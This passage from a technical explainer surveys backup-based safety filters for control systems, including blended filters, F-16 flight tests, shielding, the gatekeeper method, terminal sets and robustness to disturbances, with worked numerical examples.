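Here h describes the safe set, and the left side is the rate at which the margin at instant τ changes as the real machine moves and the simulation restarts from its new state. A similar inequality at τ = T keeps the end of the path in S₀. In the small system with T = 2, this second inequality requires u ≤ −0.486 at the edge of S, which stops the state there. The faulty network that always proposes +0.5 could push the state past 0.5 under the limited-duration filter, but this inequality prevents it from doing so.

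To compute those rates, the program must calculate how a small change in the starting state shifts the whole path. According to van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, this raises the number of equations for a system with n state variables from n to n + n², so a system with eight variables needs 72.

A *blended filter* avoids these extra equations. Let m be the smallest margin in the simulation, counting both the distance to the edge of O along the path and the distance inside S₀ at its end. The filter applies

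u = (1 − λ) × proposed control + λ × backup control, with λ = e^(−bm)

The constant b sets how early the backup control takes effect. Far inside S, λ is close to zero and the proposed control passes almost unchanged. At the edge of S, m is zero and λ is 1, so the machine follows the backup policy, which keeps it in S. The blend respects the actuator limits if the average of two permitted controls is also permitted. Unlike the quadratic program, the blend does not minimize the change to the proposed control, so it may alter one that was already safe.

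### Flight tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a blended filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental flight software. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits. The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. To their knowledge, no one had used a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

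The filter enforced an altitude floor and ceiling, a geofence (a straight boundary on the map), and a limit on the *load factor*, the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity (g). Its model had eight state variables, treated the aircraft as a point, and ignored wind.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It turned the aircraft away from the geofence while holding altitude, so it served both the geofence and altitude limits. The terminal set contained the states in which the turn was complete. With a single straight geofence, an aircraft that has turned back can fly level indefinitely without crossing it. A closed area would need a different terminal set, such as a holding circle, because the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side.

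Singletary and colleagues do not give T, but it has to cover the whole turn. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, their turning-rate formula gives about 37 seconds for a half-turn.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling, then to dive through the floor, and the aircraft stayed within both limits. λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot pulled away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the aircraft responded normally.

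In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the boundary. The filter banked it until it flew parallel to the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the fence without crossing it. Later tests combined all the limits. In one, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees beside the fence. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes.

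The team reports success on every test point, although the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The software enforced that limit by capping the commanded load factor rather than through the backup method, and the aircraft overshot the command because its real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. The other shortcomings were in performance. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as authority shifted between pilot and filter, and the filter intervened rather far from the floor. A steeper change in λ would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control close to the limit. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the model did not include airspeed as a state.

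The flights show that the method can run on a fast, complicated machine with a simplified model, but 14 test points are too few to show how often it would fail. The filter's theorem covers any proposed control that changes smoothly enough with the state, so a neural network could propose the controls instead of the pilot. Singletary and colleagues earlier used the same method on a quadcopter, with a backup policy that brakes to a near stop. The quadcopter stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical geofence.

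### Shielding and gatekeeper

Two related methods use a backup policy without a barrier inequality. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes all three methods in the same notation.

*Model predictive shielding* checks the proposed controller at regular intervals. At each check, the computer simulates the proposed controller until the next check, then the backup policy for T seconds. If this path stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the proposed controller runs until the next check. If not, the backup policy takes over. In the small system with T = 2 and a check every 0.1 seconds, the network that proposes +0.5 may act whenever x is at most 0.393. From there, x can reach at most 0.486 before the next check.

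This rule can interrupt a controller that was doing nothing dangerous. Suppose a car is in a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. A vehicle in the lane between is about to block the way. Shielding triggers the manoeuvre now because it will soon be impossible, although the car could have stayed in its lane and changed later.

*Gatekeeper* simulates many possible switching times and chooses the latest one from which the backup manoeuvre still works. In the example, it finds that the car can continue in its lane and switch to the backup after the other vehicle has passed. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the proposed controller wherever shielding does, if its search includes shielding's switching time. It also accepts the controller wherever a backup barrier filter would leave the control unchanged at the current state and all nearby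 states in S.

Their simulations compare how often each filter left the proposed controller in charge, averaged over five trials:

| Filter | Hallway with a moving obstacle | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

In the hallway, an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a side pocket. With the first two filters, it kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, then left when the simulation showed it could reach safety in time. All three filters completed the motorway task.

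The two scenarios suit gatekeeper because in both the backup manoeuvre becomes possible again after a short wait. In the small system, gatekeeper would have no advantage over shielding, because the network only pushes the state outwards and waiting makes recovery harder. Gatekeeper also takes longer to run because it searches many switching times. In the hallway, the original version averaged 10.9 milliseconds per step and shielding 1.3, although running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel removed the difference. One of the reviewers, Dimitra Panagou, helped to develop gatekeeper.

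Gatekeeper also depends more heavily on predicting the proposed controller. It may let the machine enter a state where switching immediately to the backup policy would fail, as long as the proposed controller will then bring the machine to a state where the switch works. A computer with a good model of the surroundings can simulate a neural network for ten seconds, but it can't do this for a human pilot. The blended filter on the F-16 needed only the pilot's current command.

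### Finding a terminal set

The method starts from a terminal set that must already be control-invariant, which is the property it sets out to provide, but this set can be very small. For many machines, it is enough to find one state where the machine can rest and a simple controller that holds it nearby. The simulation then extends the terminal set to a larger one that no formula describes.

*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) reduces the terminal set to a single point for linear systems. The backup policy brings the system to a chosen resting state, or *equilibrium*, in exactly T seconds with the least possible control effort. The filter can change the chosen equilibrium as the system moves, so the safe set contains every state from which the system can safely reach at least one equilibrium.

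In the small system, every state within ±0.5 is an equilibrium, because u = −x holds it still. The finite-time method therefore covers the largest possible set for any T. However, the proof requires the path to reach the equilibrium exactly, and a real machine will miss it slightly. The predicted control is constant from T onwards, so in an unstable system like this one, a small error would grow unless the filter corrected it.

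Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a linear model of an F-16 with five state variables. The aircraft had to raise its nose from 2 to 9 degrees, and all the filters they compared respected the limits. The aircraft settled more slowly than with a conventional backup controller when the horizon was 0.05 seconds, but faster when it was longer than 0.2 seconds. Extending the horizon further brought little improvement. The average solving time rose from 10.8 milliseconds at 0.05 seconds to 14.5 at 0.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for the conventional controller.

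An engineer may also know several small terminal sets, each with its own backup policy. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines the resulting safe sets. The union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant, because a machine in any of them can stay in that one. The *SafeSpace* filter lets the machine cross between overlapping sets without an abrupt change of controller, whereas an ordinary filter would confine it to the set where it started.

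None of this helps when no control-invariant set exists, as in the drifting system dx/dt = 1 + u, because there is no terminal set to find.

### Longer horizons and stored paths

A short horizon excludes states from which the backup policy could reach safety given more time. With T = 2, the braking vehicle cannot travel towards the wall faster than 2 metres per second, even from a kilometre away, because it needs one second of braking for each metre per second of speed. A longer horizon raises this speed limit but takes longer to simulate.

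Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, keep the horizon short and enlarge the terminal set while the machine runs. Their program follows a backup path beyond T and surrounds it with a chain of overlapping balls of states. It accepts a chain only if the backup policy carries every state in each ball into the next, and the last ball lies in the terminal set or in a ball from an earlier chain. Later simulations can end in any ball in an accepted chain. In the small system, the same idea would make |x| ≤ 0.486 a new terminal set, and another two-second simulation would extend it to |x| ≤ 0.498.

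In a simulation, a quadcopter had to descend from 11 metres into a slot one metre wide, with a backup policy that returned it to a hover at 12 metres. With the standard method and a five-second horizon, it stopped at 8.64 metres. With a 7.5-second horizon it stopped at 5.04 metres, and with 10 seconds it reached the goal at zero. With stored balls, it reached the goal on a five-second horizon.

The saving in computation was modest. Simulating five seconds instead of ten saved 1.3 milliseconds per step, but handling 6,229 stored balls added up to 0.5 milliseconds. Building the chains also takes time in the background. Uzun and Daş assume, without proof, that their original terminal set around the hover is valid.

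### Between the checks

The definition of S refers to every instant of the simulated path, but a computer can check only some of them. A path might leave the safe set and return between two checks. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their filter therefore enforces a looser version of S, which they assume is still safe.

An engineer can replace this assumption with a margin. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour travels 0.56 metres in 20 milliseconds, so if the computer checks the path at that interval, every position on it is within 0.28 metres of a checked one. Requiring the checked positions to stay at least 0.28 metres from every obstacle keeps the positions between them clear too, but it also rules out narrow passages.

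The infinite number of instants also complicates the barrier theory. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* proves a version of Nagumo's theorem for this case. At the edge of the set, only the instants with zero margin matter, and the motion must not reduce the margin at any of them. The theorem requires a single direction that increases the margin at all of these instants. If raising one margin always lowered another, the usual boundary test would not be reliable.

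### When the prediction is wrong

The simulation's prediction is only as accurate as its model. If an unknown force pushes the braking vehicle towards the wall with an acceleration of 0.08 metres per second squared, stopping from 4 metres per second takes 8.7 metres instead of 8. When van Wijk and colleagues simulated a disturbance of up to this size, the standard backup filter let the vehicle enter the forbidden region.

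Their remedy is to estimate the disturbance while the machine runs. The program compares the machine's actual motion with the model's prediction and includes the estimated disturbance in the next simulation. It also bounds the remaining error and how far that error could move the simulated path. The path must clear every limit by this distance, which shrinks as the estimate improves. In their test, the vehicle stayed safe and could travel faster than with a filter that always prepared for the worst disturbance.

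The tighter conditions sometimes have no solution, even when the machine is safe. The machine then follows the backup policy, which must keep it inside the terminal set under any disturbance within the known bound. The estimator needs exact measurements of the state and a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. If the disturbance is the error of a learned model, it depends on the state, so this limit must also cover how the error changes along the simulated path.

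Over a long horizon, small errors can grow very large. In the small system, an unknown constant push of at most 0.01 can move the end of the path by no more than 0.01(e^T − 1), by the general bound of van Wijk and colleagues. The table compares the backup-safe set without a push, the set that this bound can certify, and the set that is actually safe against the push:

| T (seconds) | No push | Certified by the general bound | Actually safe |
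|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.463 | ±0.456 | ±0.457 |
| 2 | ±0.486 | ±0.473 | ±0.478 |
| 3 | ±0.495 | ±0.433 | ±0.486 |
| 4 | ±0.498 | none | ±0.488 |

Lengthening the horizon beyond about two seconds shrinks the certified set, which is empty at four seconds. The bound assumes that errors grow as fast inside the terminal set as outside it, but inside it the backup policy brings neighbouring paths together. A bound designed for the particular system would be tighter. If the backup policy brings paths together everywhere, the effect of a bounded error stays limited however long the horizon.

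### A learned backup policy

The backup policies in the F-16 flights, the comparative review and the quadcopter's descent were designed by hand. A learned policy might recover the machine from many more states. Its mistakes on the way to the terminal set would do little harm, because if the simulated path leaves the safe set or fails to reach the terminal set, the filter excludes that starting state. The engineer does not have to verify the network in every state, because the simulation checks the path the machine would take.

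Once the state is inside the terminal set, the policy has to keep the system safe forever, and no finite simulation can confirm that it will. Suppose a network in the small system has learned −1.25x + 0.15 instead of −1.25x, with the same cap. From x = 0.27, a two-second simulation ends just inside the supposed terminal set |x| ≤ 0.4, so the filter counts the state as permanently safe. If the policy keeps running, the state leaves that set immediately afterwards and passes 0.5 less than three seconds later, after which no control can keep it safe. The simulation proves safety only for its two seconds, because the learned policy does not keep the state inside the supposed terminal set.

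The solution is for the network to bring the machine back and a simpler, proven controller to hold it there. According to Kim and colleagues, the original version of model predictive shielding already separates these two jobs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to bring the machine back. Switching between the two controllers may make the control input jump. Shielding can tolerate this, but the proofs for the barrier and blended filters need a backup policy without jumps.

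If the network has to do both jobs, someone must prove that it keeps the terminal set forward invariant. Existing verification programs handle this kind of problem best, since the controller is fixed and the set can be small. The proof must also cover errors in the model, so the modelled inward speed at the edge of the terminal set has to exceed the largest possible error. In the small system with the hand-designed policy, the state at 0.4 moves inwards at 0.1 per second, so the terminal set stays invariant under any error smaller than 0.1 per second.
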